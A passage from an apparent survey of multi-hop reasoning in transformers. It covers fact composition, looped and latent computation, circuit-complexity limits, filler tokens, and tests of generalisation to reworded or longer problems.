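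They call the success with isolated first facts illusory. A transformer reads from left to right, so its internal state at the word "teacher" is the same whether the text stops there or continues with "home town". Learning the single statement about Ada's teacher therefore shapes the same vector that a two-hop question will use. In their view, the network "cheats" by reusing this vector and has not learned to apply the fact in a new role. "Illusory" seems too harsh, because the network does answer questions that were not in its training data, using the right middle entity, and sharing an internal state between tasks is one way a stored operation can become reusable. But they are right that the benefit depends on an accident of word order and doesn't extend to the second fact.

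### What the upper layers learn

The second lookup can work on a new question only if the upper layers receive the same representation of Bo however the network arrived at him. Zhang and colleagues tested this by patching. In a training question with Bo as the intermediate answer, they replaced the layer-5 vector at "teacher" with one from an unrelated statement that also leads to Bo, such as "Cy's boss is Bo". If the network represents Bo consistently, the answer should still be Dell.

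Early in training, the swap usually made the answer wrong. It first began to succeed more often with vectors taken from combined facts, around the time the network began to answer new questions made of combined facts. Swaps using vectors from isolated facts improved later, along with accuracy on questions that start with an isolated fact. Replacing the vector with random noise made the answers wrong, so they depended on the vector.

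In a similar test, Ye and colleagues moved the vector for a middle entity into a question with a different second relation and checked whether the network's answer changed to fit the new pair of entity and relation. It almost never did before the network had generalised. The middle entity was readable long before then. The logit lens could read it from the vector in 92% of cases while the network was still only memorising.

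A consistent representation of Bo still doesn't help if the second fact is isolated. Zhang and colleagues trace this to what the upper layers do with a single statement. When the network completes "Bo, home town", the lower layers have retrieved Dell by layer 5, so the upper layers only have to turn the vector for Dell into the word "Dell". However long the network trains on the statement, the upper layers never have to get from Bo to Dell.

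Two tests support this account. In the first, the researchers fitted a linear map from the layer-5 vector to the final vector. The fit was nearly perfect for single statements but much worse for two-hop questions, which suggests that the upper layers do more processing on two-hop questions. In the second, more direct test, the researchers blocked attention from the last relation to the earlier token it depends on, in layers 6 to 8 only. This reduced accuracy on two-hop questions almost to zero but hardly affected single statements.

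### Running the same layers twice

If the diagnosis is right, training the upper layers on the isolated facts in a form they can use should fix the problem. Zhang and colleagues collected the network's internal vectors for entities and relations, fed pairs such as Bo and "home town" directly into layer 6, and trained layers 6 to 8 to produce the right answer. This training included no new two-hop questions, but the network's accuracy improved substantially on both kinds of question it had been failing.

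The other repair gives the top four layers the same weights as the bottom four, so that each input runs through one set of four layers twice. Both lookups can then use every fact stored in the network. The same layers also have to process words on the first run and intermediate results on the second, which pushes the two into a common format. In the standard network, the vector for a middle entity at layer 5 had a cosine similarity of about 0 with the vector for the same entity, read as a word, at layer 1, compared with 0.81 in the looped network.

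The looped network answered most of the questions that the standard one got wrong, without any extra training data. The 97% and 84% in the table are the best figures Zhang and colleagues report for isolated second facts. In an appendix, they report that the looped network scored only about 60% when both facts were isolated, and that deeper versions did better. A network modelled on Llama scored 83% when only the second fact was isolated and 54% when both were. On natural-language facts from Wikidata, mostly about well-connected people, the two kinds of network scored between 62% and 79% on questions with an isolated second fact.

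These results are good evidence that the standard network had stored the facts but couldn't access them when it needed to. A written step provides the same access as looping, because the word "Bo" enters at the lowest layers, where the facts are stored. Zhang and colleagues point out that Xinhao Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a network in the same world to write the middle entity, and it answered nearly 100% of the questions made from two isolated facts. This fits the view that models reason by chaining short written steps. However, the looped network shows that writing isn't necessary if the architecture passes a result back through the same weights.

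### The cost of more links

A model that has learned to look up one relation at a time should need little new training to answer longer questions. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*. They trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture from scratch on questions with two, three or four links. Their larger set of facts covers 500 entities, each with 20 relations. Questions can start from any of 100 entities, so there are $100 \times 20^k$ possible questions with $k$ links.

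| Links | Possible questions | Smallest training set that gave over 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

The network reached nearly perfect accuracy at every length when it was trained on enough questions of that length. With half as many four-link questions as the table shows, it scored 6.3%. The researchers conclude that the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of links. It does, but the number of possible questions grows even faster, so the share of them that the network needed in training fell from half to an eighth. These shares are rough because the researchers tried only a few training set sizes, and only one for two links.

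The number of relation combinations seems to account for most of the training data needed. When Yao and colleagues fixed the first two relations in every four-link question and varied only the last two, 20,000 questions were enough. A network also needed only 100,000 four-link questions, instead of 2 million, when it learned two-link questions first, then three-link and then four-link ones. Mixing the shorter questions in from the start helped much less.

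Inside the trained network, the middle entities became important in order, with the first in the lowest layer and later ones higher up. So it did carry out the steps, but each in its own layers, which would explain why practice at one stage did not simply transfer to the next. The researchers also prove that a transformer with $L$ layers, $H$ attention heads per layer, vectors of length $d$ and numbers of $p$ bits needs

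$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

for some sets of relations, provided that attention doesn't depend on the starting entity. At 16 bits, the denominator for their network is about 1.2 million, so the bound says nothing useful about four links. The layer-by-layer pattern they observed is much better evidence that depth matters. They found the same hunger for data in pretrained GPT-2 models and in versions with up to 770 million parameters, but tested nothing larger.

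### A map instead of a chain

A network can sometimes answer without working through the chain of facts. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained networks on a graph in which many separate paths of equal length lead away from a hub. The network was given the last node on a path and had to name the first node after the hub, which appears to require tracing the whole path back. The training data included every link in both directions, but the answers for only 75% of the paths.

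On the remaining paths, transformers named the right node with up to 100% accuracy, in graphs of as many as 50,000 nodes and with paths of six to ten links. They did this in one pass, without supervision on the intermediate nodes. Similar networks fail when a graph of this kind is in the prompt instead, even if the graph is tiny.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues explain the success by distinguishing two ways of storing a link between $u$ and $v$. In an associative memory, each node has an arbitrary vector $\Phi$, and a separate matrix $W$ holds the list of links. In a geometric memory, the arrangement of the vectors carries the information:

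$$\text{score}_{\text{assoc}} = \Phi(u)^{\top} W\, \Phi(v), \qquad \text{score}_{\text{geom}} = \Phi(u) \cdot \Phi(v).$$

The associative score is high only for direct neighbours, so a path of ten links takes ten lookups. In the geometric case, nodes that are close in the graph have similar vectors even if they never appeared together. All the nodes on a path form a cluster, so the network can pick the hub's neighbour nearest to the given endpoint in a single comparison instead of searching over many steps.

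The networks' vectors formed such clusters even when the training data contained only single links and no questions about paths. When the researchers froze the vectors at arbitrary values, which leaves only the lookup table, the networks failed at composition.

The researchers say it is unclear why training produces a map at all. On very small graphs, a lookup table fitted the data after two updates, while the map took about 100. The task did not require a map, and the map was not a more compact way to store the links. The researchers suggest that training gradually emphasises the broadest patterns in the graph, though they have worked this out only for a much simpler network. They see the map's late appearance as a minimal case of grokking.

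Wang and colleagues found something similar in a harder version of their comparison task. They withheld some people's ages and gave the network only comparisons between those people and others whose ages it had been given. The network inferred most of the missing ages and got 99.3% of comparisons between two people whose ages were withheld right. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both current in early 2024, did little better than chance with the same facts in the prompt.

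Following ten links in one comparison is compatible with Yao and colleagues' finding that four links need millions of examples, because the tasks differ. On the hub graph, every question is about which path a node is on, so a model can answer them all with one arrangement of the nodes. In Yao and colleagues' world, a question can follow any of 160,000 sequences of relations, and no single arrangement can put each starting point next to all its different destinations.

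A map doesn't fit neatly into the distinction between templates and procedures, and neither does the line on which Geerts and colleagues' small transformer placed its ranked images. A map's answers are also approximate, so it can suggest links that do not exist. Noroozizadeh and colleagues note that the evidence so far comes only from symbolic tasks.

### From invented facts to ordinary text

These networks are tiny, and they are trained repeatedly on the same examples, built from random facts. At 512 examples per update, Wang and colleagues' network had gone through its training data more than 1,100 times by the time it generalised. A large language model is trained on most of its text once or a few times, so such slow grokking may be rare in practice.

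Ordinary text may also offer too few combinations. Zhang and colleagues report that the facts behind 2WikiMultiHopQA, a benchmark based on Wikipedia, have a ratio $\phi$ of about 0.5. At that level a generalising circuit saves little or no storage. Roman Abramov and colleagues (2025) raised the ratio to 6.25 by adding facts. A network could then answer new questions built from facts it had seen in combination, but not from facts it had seen only in isolation. Zhang and colleagues chose an unusually dense group of facts for their own test on Wikidata. But a benchmark is a small sample, and nobody has measured how often a given fact appears as a second step in pretraining text. The ratio could be high for famous facts.

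The rule that a fact must have come second in training explains some puzzling results from pretrained models. Balesni and colleagues' models couldn't link two invented facts, but one model sometimes succeeded when the second fact was real. The real facts had presumably come second many times in the original training, while the invented ones never had. Facts about countries may likewise have come second more often than facts about years, though this is a guess.

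One of Balesni and colleagues' results fits the small-network account less well. They trained the second fact into the upper layers, where it is missing according to that account, and accuracy stayed at chance. So the location of a fact is probably only part of the problem, and the upper layers must also recognise the form in which the middle entity reaches them. Zhang and colleagues' loop changes both at once, so its success doesn't show how much each contributes. Ye and colleagues describe their results as preliminary guidance about large models, which seems a fair description.

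Much larger training runs suggest the same for facts given in the prompt. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models of up to 8 billion parameters from scratch on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of ordinary web text. In one test, the prompt lists the birth years of three people and states that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them. The model must then give the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy.

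After training on a trillion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50%, which a model could get by ruling out one of the three years and guessing between the other two. All the other models stayed within five points of guessing. Most of the advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text were mixed into the prompt. The transformers failed to use one result to look up another, although they could still find a single fact in a prompt of that length, correctly answering at least 99.5% of direct questions about a stated birth year.

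These models had no further training after pretraining and had to answer immediately. Their results show that a trillion tokens of good web text can leave a model unreliable at even a simple link between two stated facts. The figures don't measure what current systems can do, because Meta trained its own 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 15 times as many tokens, and commercial models also get extensive training on reasoning. Allen-Zhu recommends mixing simple reasoning examples into pretraining from early on, because his earlier experiments suggest that such skills are hard to add afterwards. His recommendation is consistent with what the small networks needed, but none of the 64 runs tested it.

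## How many steps fit into one pass through the network

In Yao and colleagues' small network, each link in a chain of facts took up its own layers, so a long enough chain would have used them all. Larger models can run out of layers too. GPT-3 has 96 layers, but for many problems it can carry out far more than 96 steps before it writes something down, because a network can do much of its work in parallel. Still, there are probably problems that no fixed number of layers can solve at every length.

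### The limit on a fixed number of layers

Theorists study this by comparing transformers with circuits made of simple gates. A threshold gate takes any number of bits and outputs 1 if at least $k$ of them are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the yes-or-no problems that circuits of these gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length.

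Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. Their proof simulates the transformer with a circuit of threshold gates. The hard part of simulating an attention head is its weighted average over many positions, but threshold gates can add any number of short numbers in a fixed number of gate layers. Each transformer layer therefore becomes a fixed number of gate layers, so a longer prompt makes the circuit wider but not deeper.

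The proof assumes that each number in the network has a length in bits proportional to $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens in the prompt. That is enough to point to any position (numbering a million of them takes 20 bits) but not to pack a long prompt into one vector. Earlier proofs that transformers can compute anything a computer can assumed unlimited precision. Real models use 16 or 32 bits at every length, which is stricter still. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that constant precision shrinks the class to AC⁰, whose circuits can't tell whether most of their input bits are 1. The proof also assumes that the MLPs need little memory and that the model never reads its own output. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) strengthened the result by showing that first-order logic, with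 an added quantifier for "most positions", can express whatever such a transformer computes.

Most theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows as a power of the input's length, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer can, in one pass, solve every system of linear equations or decide for every grammar and string whether the grammar generates the string. These results are about exact solutions on sufficiently long inputs. A real model with enough layers might still solve every case anyone gives it, so the results don't establish how many steps a particular model can take.

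### Parity and five cups

Writers on this subject sometimes give parity as an example of a problem beyond a fixed-depth transformer, as Pan and colleagues do in their survey. This is a mistake, because threshold gates can check every odd number of 1s at once:

$$\text{parity}(x) = \bigvee_{k\ \text{odd}} \Big( \big[\textstyle\sum_i x_i \ge k\big] \wedge \neg\big[\textstyle\sum_i x_i \ge k+1\big] \Big).$$

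The expression in brackets is true when there are exactly $k$ ones, and the large symbol on the left means "or". A few layers of gates are enough for inputs of any length. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) gives a version that needs only one transformer layer, in which attention counts the ones and the MLP computes whether the count is odd. The confusion probably comes from older results about "hard" attention, where each head can attend to only one position. Transformers with hard attention can compute only functions in AC⁰, which doesn't include parity.

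Tracking where each of five cups ends up after many shuffles is a better example. In 1986 David Barrington showed that combining permutations of five things is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Theorists believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰ but have not proved it. If they are right, Liu and colleagues' results imply that no transformer with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable width can track five cups through arbitrarily many shuffles.

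A fixed number of layers can track four cups through any number of shuffles. Permutations of four things are "solvable", so a process built from them splits into simple counters and memory cells, and a transformer layer can run each of these over the whole input at once. Liu and colleagues prove this with a 1965 theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes, which breaks finite-state processes into simpler ones, somewhat as whole numbers factor into primes. Whether a fixed number of layers is enough for a problem therefore depends on the problem's structure, and the number of steps a person would take is a poor guide.

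### What written steps add

Writing out intermediate steps lets a model carry out more sequential steps than fit into one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds to what a transformer can compute for a prompt of $n$ tokens.

| Number of written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
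| Proportional to $\log n$ | Little more, and only problems that need very little memory |
| Proportional to $n$ | All finite-state problems, including the five cups |
| Any power of $n$ | Exactly the problems in P |

They found no specific problem where a logarithmic number of steps would help. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a tighter bound that keeps such transformers inside TC⁰.

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that written steps add power by showing how a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording the symbol written and the direction of the move. It has no tape, so it uses these tokens as its memory. To read the current cell, it adds up all the past moves to get the machine's tape position, then finds the last token written at that position.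 The construction uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified normalisation step.

More steps continue to add power beyond this. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) prove that

$$\mathrm{CoT}(r(n)) \subsetneq \mathrm{CoT}\big(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}\big)$$

for any $\varepsilon > 0$ and any reasonable $r(n)$ that is at least $n$, where $\mathrm{CoT}(r(n))$ is the class of problems that transformers can solve in about $r(n)$ written steps. Earlier work had shown how transformers and Turing machines can simulate each other, and this already implied that raising $r(n)$ to the ninth power adds problems. To get a sharper result, Le and colleagues attach dummy symbols to the prompt. This makes a hard problem count as an easier problem about a longer prompt. If a slightly larger budget added nothing, the padding would extend that equality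 to larger and larger budgets until it contradicted the ninth-power result.

Unlike the claim about five cups, this theorem doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture. But it concerns growth over all lengths, so it doesn't show that 1,072 steps are better than 1,000 on a prompt of 1,000 tokens. Like the other positive results here, it guarantees only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

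### Eight links in three rounds

The circuit limit still allows many steps in one pass, and a simple trick shows how many. Suppose the prompt contains nine names, each with a pointer to one of the nine. The model has to start at A and follow eight pointers, through D, G, B, H, C, F and E to I, which points to itself. The first row below shows the pointers given in the prompt.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
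|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hop | D | H | F | G | I | E | B | C | I |
| 2 hops | G | C | E | B | I | I | H | F | I |
| 4 hops | H | E | I | C | I | I | F | I | I |
| 8 hops | I | I | I | I | I | I | I | I | I |

To fill in the second row, each name looks up its pointer's own pointer. A points to D and D points to G, so A's entry becomes G. The third row does the same with the second, and the fourth with the third. If $T_k(i)$ is the name $k$ hops from $i$, every round computes

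$$T_{2k}(i) = T_k\big(T_k(i)\big).$$

Three rounds therefore cover eight hops, and ten rounds cover 1,024. For a number that is not a power of two, such as 13, the network can combine the tables for 8, 4 and 1. Attention suits this well because every position can use its current entry as a query at the same time. Most of the work is wasted, since the question isn't about B or F.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a task of this kind that repeats the induction head's operation. In the string "baebcabebdea", the last letter is "a". The letter after the previous "a" is "b", which is the answer for one hop. The letter after the "b" before that one is "c", the answer for two hops. They prove that a transformer with one attention head per layer can do $k$ hops with

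$$L = \lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

layers, which is only 11 layers for 1,000 hops. If a standard conjecture about parallel computing is true, a transformer of moderate width can't manage with a depth that grows more slowly than $\log k$.

Writing the steps down can be much less efficient for this task. A one-layer transformer of moderate width must write at least $k$ tokens to follow $k$ hops, whereas a deeper one with about $\log_2 k$ layers can answer without writing any steps. Sanford and colleagues leave open how deeper models that also write steps would compare.

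Liu and colleagues apply the same idea to processes that change state at every input. A network can combine the first shuffle with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, then combine the results in pairs, instead of following the cups from one arrangement to the next. Each combined shuffle is another permutation. A thousand shuffles take about ten rounds, so tracking even the five cups needs only modest depth for any number of shuffles likely to arise in practice. Liu and colleagues call such solutions shortcuts, but they are exact, unlike a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

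The pointer trick requires each link to have its own position in the prompt, where a layer can update it. Facts stored in the weights have no such position, so a network asked about the spouse of Ada's teacher can't update its entries for everyone's spouse while it looks up the teacher. This may be why Yao and colleagues' network worked through its links one at a time. The figure of 11 layers for 1,000 hops therefore doesn't apply to questions about stored facts.

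### What trained networks do with their layers

Sanford and colleagues also trained networks with two to six layers on the same task, using strings of 100 letters. Four layers were enough for up to 4 hops, five for 8 and six for 16, as the formula predicts. A six-layer network that followed one hop per layer could have managed only 6. The attention patterns in the trained networks also closely matched the intermediate results in the proof.

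A network with plenty of layers may take hops one at a time instead of doubling. Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, trained a 12-layer transformer on questions with at most four hops, and it performed one hop at a time in successive layers before passing the result to the top. In one version of the task, each number gave the distance to jump back, and in the other, each pair of letters named the first letter of an earlier pair. The network learned the number version gradually, from one hop up to four, but learned all lengths of the letter version at almost the same time. The letter version also worked on much longer inputs, both in this network and in existing language models. At least in this case, matching by content made the stored operation more general because, as Urrutia and colleagues explain, heads that match symbols stay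 accurate on longer inputs than heads that count positions.

Jannik Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to find the path from the root of a tree to a given node. According to Pan and colleagues, it worked backwards from the goal, climbing one level per layer. Working backwards is sensible because every node has only one parent, whereas a search from the root has to choose a branch at every fork. The network also traced other parts of the tree in parallel and stored them at spare token positions. When the path was too long even for that, it used a heuristic that looked one step ahead. Test accuracy alone might not have revealed that the network solved part of the problem exactly and used an approximation for the rest.

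Hou, Li and colleagues, in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (2023), looked for reasoning trees in attention patterns. In one task, GPT-2 had to name the $k$-th smallest of 16 numbers. The tree for this task has the $k$ smallest numbers as leaves and the answer as its root. Their method, MechanisticProbe, takes the attention from the last token, averages it over heads, and uses a simple classifier to predict which numbers belong to the tree and at what height. Each score is

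$$S = \frac{F - F_{\text{rand}}}{1 - F_{\text{rand}}},$$

where $F$ is the classifier's F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy, and $F_{\text{rand}}$ is its score on an untrained network. For the fifth-smallest number, GPT-2 scored about 88% on both parts after fine-tuning, compared with 24% and 14% before. The lower layers attended to the five smallest numbers and the upper layers picked out the answer. Removing the heads that the probe had identified reduced accuracy significantly.

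That is decent evidence of work in two stages, but these trees have only one level above the leaves. Hou and colleagues also found reasoning trees for most examples when they tested the original LLaMA on short logical proofs and school science questions. For the proofs, they again kept only trees with at most one level above the leaves, so the method tells us little about how LLaMA handles long chains.

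Liu and colleagues found that ordinary training led shallow transformers to parallel solutions on a wide variety of processes. These solutions were brittle and tended to fail on sequences longer than those in training. The transformers also did worse than recurrent networks, which update a state one input at a time, when training gave only indirect or incomplete information about the correct states. An exact parallel algorithm existed in each case, but the trained version was reliable only near its training data, as Chollet would have predicted.

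### Three ways to add steps without writing them

Developers can also give a model more internal computation. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times, and Zhang and colleagues used this method to fix two-hop failures. Jonas Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a model that varies the number of repetitions. Doubling should suit looped models well, because every round is the same operation and can use the same weights. A model with continuous thoughts feeds the final layer's output vector back in as the next input, without first turning it into a word. A third method adds filler tokens, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer.

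They differ in what they send back to the first layer. For a model with $L$ layers and $m$ extra tokens or thoughts, or $r$ runs through the loop, the longest possible sequences are as follows.

| Method | What returns to the first layer | Layers that can act in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | nothing the model has computed | $L$ |
| Looped layers | the vector at every position | $rL$ |
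| Continuous thoughts | one vector per thought | $(m+1)L$ |
| Written steps | one token per step | $(m+1)L$ |

The dots are the same whatever the model has worked out so far, so they make the computation wider but not deeper. A transformer with a reasonable number of them is still confined to TC⁰. Continuous thoughts add as much depth as written steps and can each carry far more information than a token, which conveys at most 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 entries. However, they lack the protection against small errors that a definite word gives.

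### Whether continuous thoughts contain the steps

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, examined CODI, a training method for continuous thoughts. The same model learns both to write its steps and to produce six vectors in their place, and training pulls its internal state just before the answer towards the state it has after writing. Their task was a running calculation with known intermediate values,

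$$s_t = s_{t-1}x_t + 1 \pmod{50},$$

and their main model was a small transformer with three layers.

With two hops, the middle value was readable in all six thoughts, and replacing vectors showed that the model used it. When the researchers changed an early input and then restored the original vector at the marker that opens the thoughts, accuracy recovered fully. Restoring the first thought recovered about 80%, and restoring the second recovered about 70% in the earlier layers. Restoring any later thought recovered nothing. The model combined the last input with the result only at the answer, bypassing the thoughts. With three hops, both middle values appeared.

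With four or more hops, only the last one or two middle values were readable. The six thoughts had enough room for the rest, so the model must have been doing something else. Liang and Pan attribute this to steps that erase information about earlier inputs. If an input is 10, for example, $10s+1 \pmod{50}$ can only be 1, 11, 21, 31 or 41, so most of the information about $s$ is lost. A model can then do well by concentrating on recent inputs. With a prime modulus, only an input of 0 erases information. Signs of step-by-step work largely vanished for prime moduli, and accuracy fell. Varying the share of steps that lose information had the same effect in a different task, which supports the explanation.

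The theory does not predict this failure. Calculations of this form are solvable in the same sense as shuffles of four cups, so some fixed number of layers could handle chains of any length, although three might be too few. The failure seems to come largely from the method the model learned in training. The missing values may also have been present in a form that the probes couldn't read.

*Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (Amos, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the thoughts directly. It adds a small module to a language model that reads the upper layers after every few tokens of the question and writes a short note, such as "tails" after someone flips a coin. A second module compresses the note into vectors, which the model adds to the next few tokens near the bottom of the network. The notes never enter the main text. Because people or programs supply the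 correct notes during training, the model can learn from all of them in parallel, which takes much less computation than training through a chain of unlabelled vectors.

This method, called Thinking States, was compared with direct answers and written steps on two tasks that require tracking changes. One was parity, expressed as coin flips, and the other involved several variables that affect one another. Every model reached 100% accuracy on the lengths seen in training. The table gives accuracy on longer sequences, up to 100 changes.

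| Task and longest training sequence | Direct answer | Written steps | Thinking States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, 10 | 54.7% | 12.4% | 98.4% |
| Parity, 40 | 59.6% | 64.4% | 100% |
| Variables, 10 | 2.2% | 6.8% | 33.8% |
| Variables, 40 | 2.2% | 87.8% | 97.7% |

One transformer layer can compute parity, but a language model with half a billion parameters did little better than chance at it on sequences longer than those it was trained on. Writing out intermediate steps makes far more problems solvable in theory, but the model did worse than chance with them when it had trained only on short sequences. These results are good reasons not to treat the theorems as predictions about trained models.

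The advantage was smaller on other tasks. On GSM8K, written steps scored 60.5%, Thinking States 42.2% and direct answers 34.1%. Coconut, which uses continuous thoughts without labels, scored 32.7%, so its thoughts did not help. On two-hop questions, Thinking States matched written steps and was about 20% faster. The comparison between the two latent methods isn't entirely fair, because Thinking States' notes are in words and are just kept out of the main text. Its scores are good evidence that sending results back to the lower layers helps, but weaker evidence that a model can invent its own wordless steps.

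### What happens during the dots

Filler tokens did not help the commercial models that Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested in 2023, but later models do benefit, without special training. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt found that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examines what happens inside two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, at the filler-token positions.

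| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add two facts (the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon) | 21% to 24% | 27% to 36% |
| Give a letter of a name the model must first recall | 61% to 70% | 69% to 75% |
| Solve a short system of equations | 31% to 61% | 18% to 36% |

Dots, numbers and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler, but scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question did not help, as expected if the model uses filler positions to work on the question.

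With the logit lens, the researchers could see the first atomic number in the early dots, the second in later ones and the sum just before the answer. They then took the stored vectors for the dots from one question and put them into another. In a task that adds a single fact to a given number, this raised the first question's answer from about 96th place in the model's ranking to 11th, and made it the model's answer in 13% of cases. The dots therefore carry intermediate results that the model uses, but the model also uses other information.

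The dots do not seem to work like a chain of thought. When DeepSeek wrote out its solution to the equations, each value appeared in its activations just before it wrote that value. With dots, the values appeared in the same order across layers as when it answered immediately, but over more positions. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the process looks more like an ordinary single pass spread out than like a written derivation. One would expect this from the architecture, because a dot cannot carry results from the upper layers back to the lower ones.

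When DeepSeek added two facts incorrectly, both numbers were usually present but the sum was missing. Extra positions let a model look up two facts in parallel, but the addition can't start until both are found, and too few layers may be left by then. The equations are harder to explain this way because they are the most sequential of these tasks, yet they gained the most. Their chain was short enough for DeepSeek to solve almost a third of them without any dots, so perhaps the extra positions helped it find the right equations earlier and left more layers for the arithmetic.

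## Whether models solve problems unlike those they were trained on

A model can have enough layers for a problem, or enough room to write out the steps, and still fail because the problem is unlike those in its training data. A problem can be unfamiliar in its wording, its length or its kind, and the four views make different predictions about each.

| View | New wording | Greater length | New kind of problem |
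|---|---|---|---|
| Models retrieve templates | works if the right template comes up, goes badly wrong if familiar wording brings up another | fails beyond the lengths the templates cover | fails, unless the model searches for a new program |
| Reasoning is pattern recognition | accuracy varies by degrees with how familiar the wording is | declines gradually | depends on how closely the problem resembles known ones |
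| Training builds general procedures | no effect | works until the model runs out of room | works if the model has the operations it needs |
| Reasoning is a chain of small steps | little effect if each step stays familiar | works, but errors add up | works if each step is familiar |

Outside researchers can't be certain that a test problem was absent from a commercial model's training data, so they usually start from a familiar problem and change one thing about it.

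### Changing the wording

The best-known early test of this type is Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). It took 100 school mathematics questions from GSM8K, replaced the names and numbers with variables, and generated 50 versions of each. Most models scored somewhat lower on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The strongest models' scores hardly changed, though, and GPT-4o stayed at about 95%. At that level, a model's score on 100 questions typically varies by about two points by chance, so the smaller drops are weak evidence of a real decline.

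Accuracy fell much further, by as much as 65%, when the researchers added a remark that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. Even the reasoning model o1-preview lost 17.5 percentage points. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, yet some models subtracted the five small ones. Chollet's view predicts this kind of mistake, because in school problems a comparison that includes a number often does call for subtraction. Subtracting may also have been a reasonable guess about what the question meant, since textbooks seldom include irrelevant numbers.

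A similar weakness appears in much newer models. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet for *The Riddle Riddle* and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered every question ten times. A hundred people each answered three original riddles and three altered ones.

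| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models looked for a trick that was no longer there. The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

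This is good evidence that stored answers can interfere with reasoning. As with the renamed Blocks World puzzles, a proper template would still have worked after the change. A model that still answers that Sunday is a horse has probably retrieved a specific answer associated with familiar wording.

The comparison with people is less fair than it looks. Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle. That makes sense for measuring reasoning, but it left the people with no memorised answer to resist. Someone who has told the cowboy joke for years might also blurt out the horse's name. A few of the altered riddles are also strange questions. One asks how a girl is using a book that she is holding open and reading, and it is reasonable to suspect a catch.

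None of the nine models ran in thinking mode, and the prompt asked for one definite answer and a one-sentence explanation. In Bertolazzi and colleagues' experiments with syllogisms, writing out the steps nearly removed the influence of irrelevant content on Qwen3-14B, and it might do the same here. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually switched to a literal reading even without writing out the steps, and answered 91% of the questions correctly across both sets. The study shows that familiar wording can mislead some recent models when they answer quickly, but it didn't test the same models when they write at length.

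### Making the puzzle longer

Lengthening a problem tests whether a model can keep applying a step it already performs correctly. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), also from Apple, is the most disputed test of this. It used four puzzles that can be lengthened without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the last, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n-1$ moves. In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces on a line must swap sides. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The fourth puzzle was Blocks World, which Kambhampati's group had used.

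The researchers compared reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same base, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Both kinds solved almost none of the large ones.

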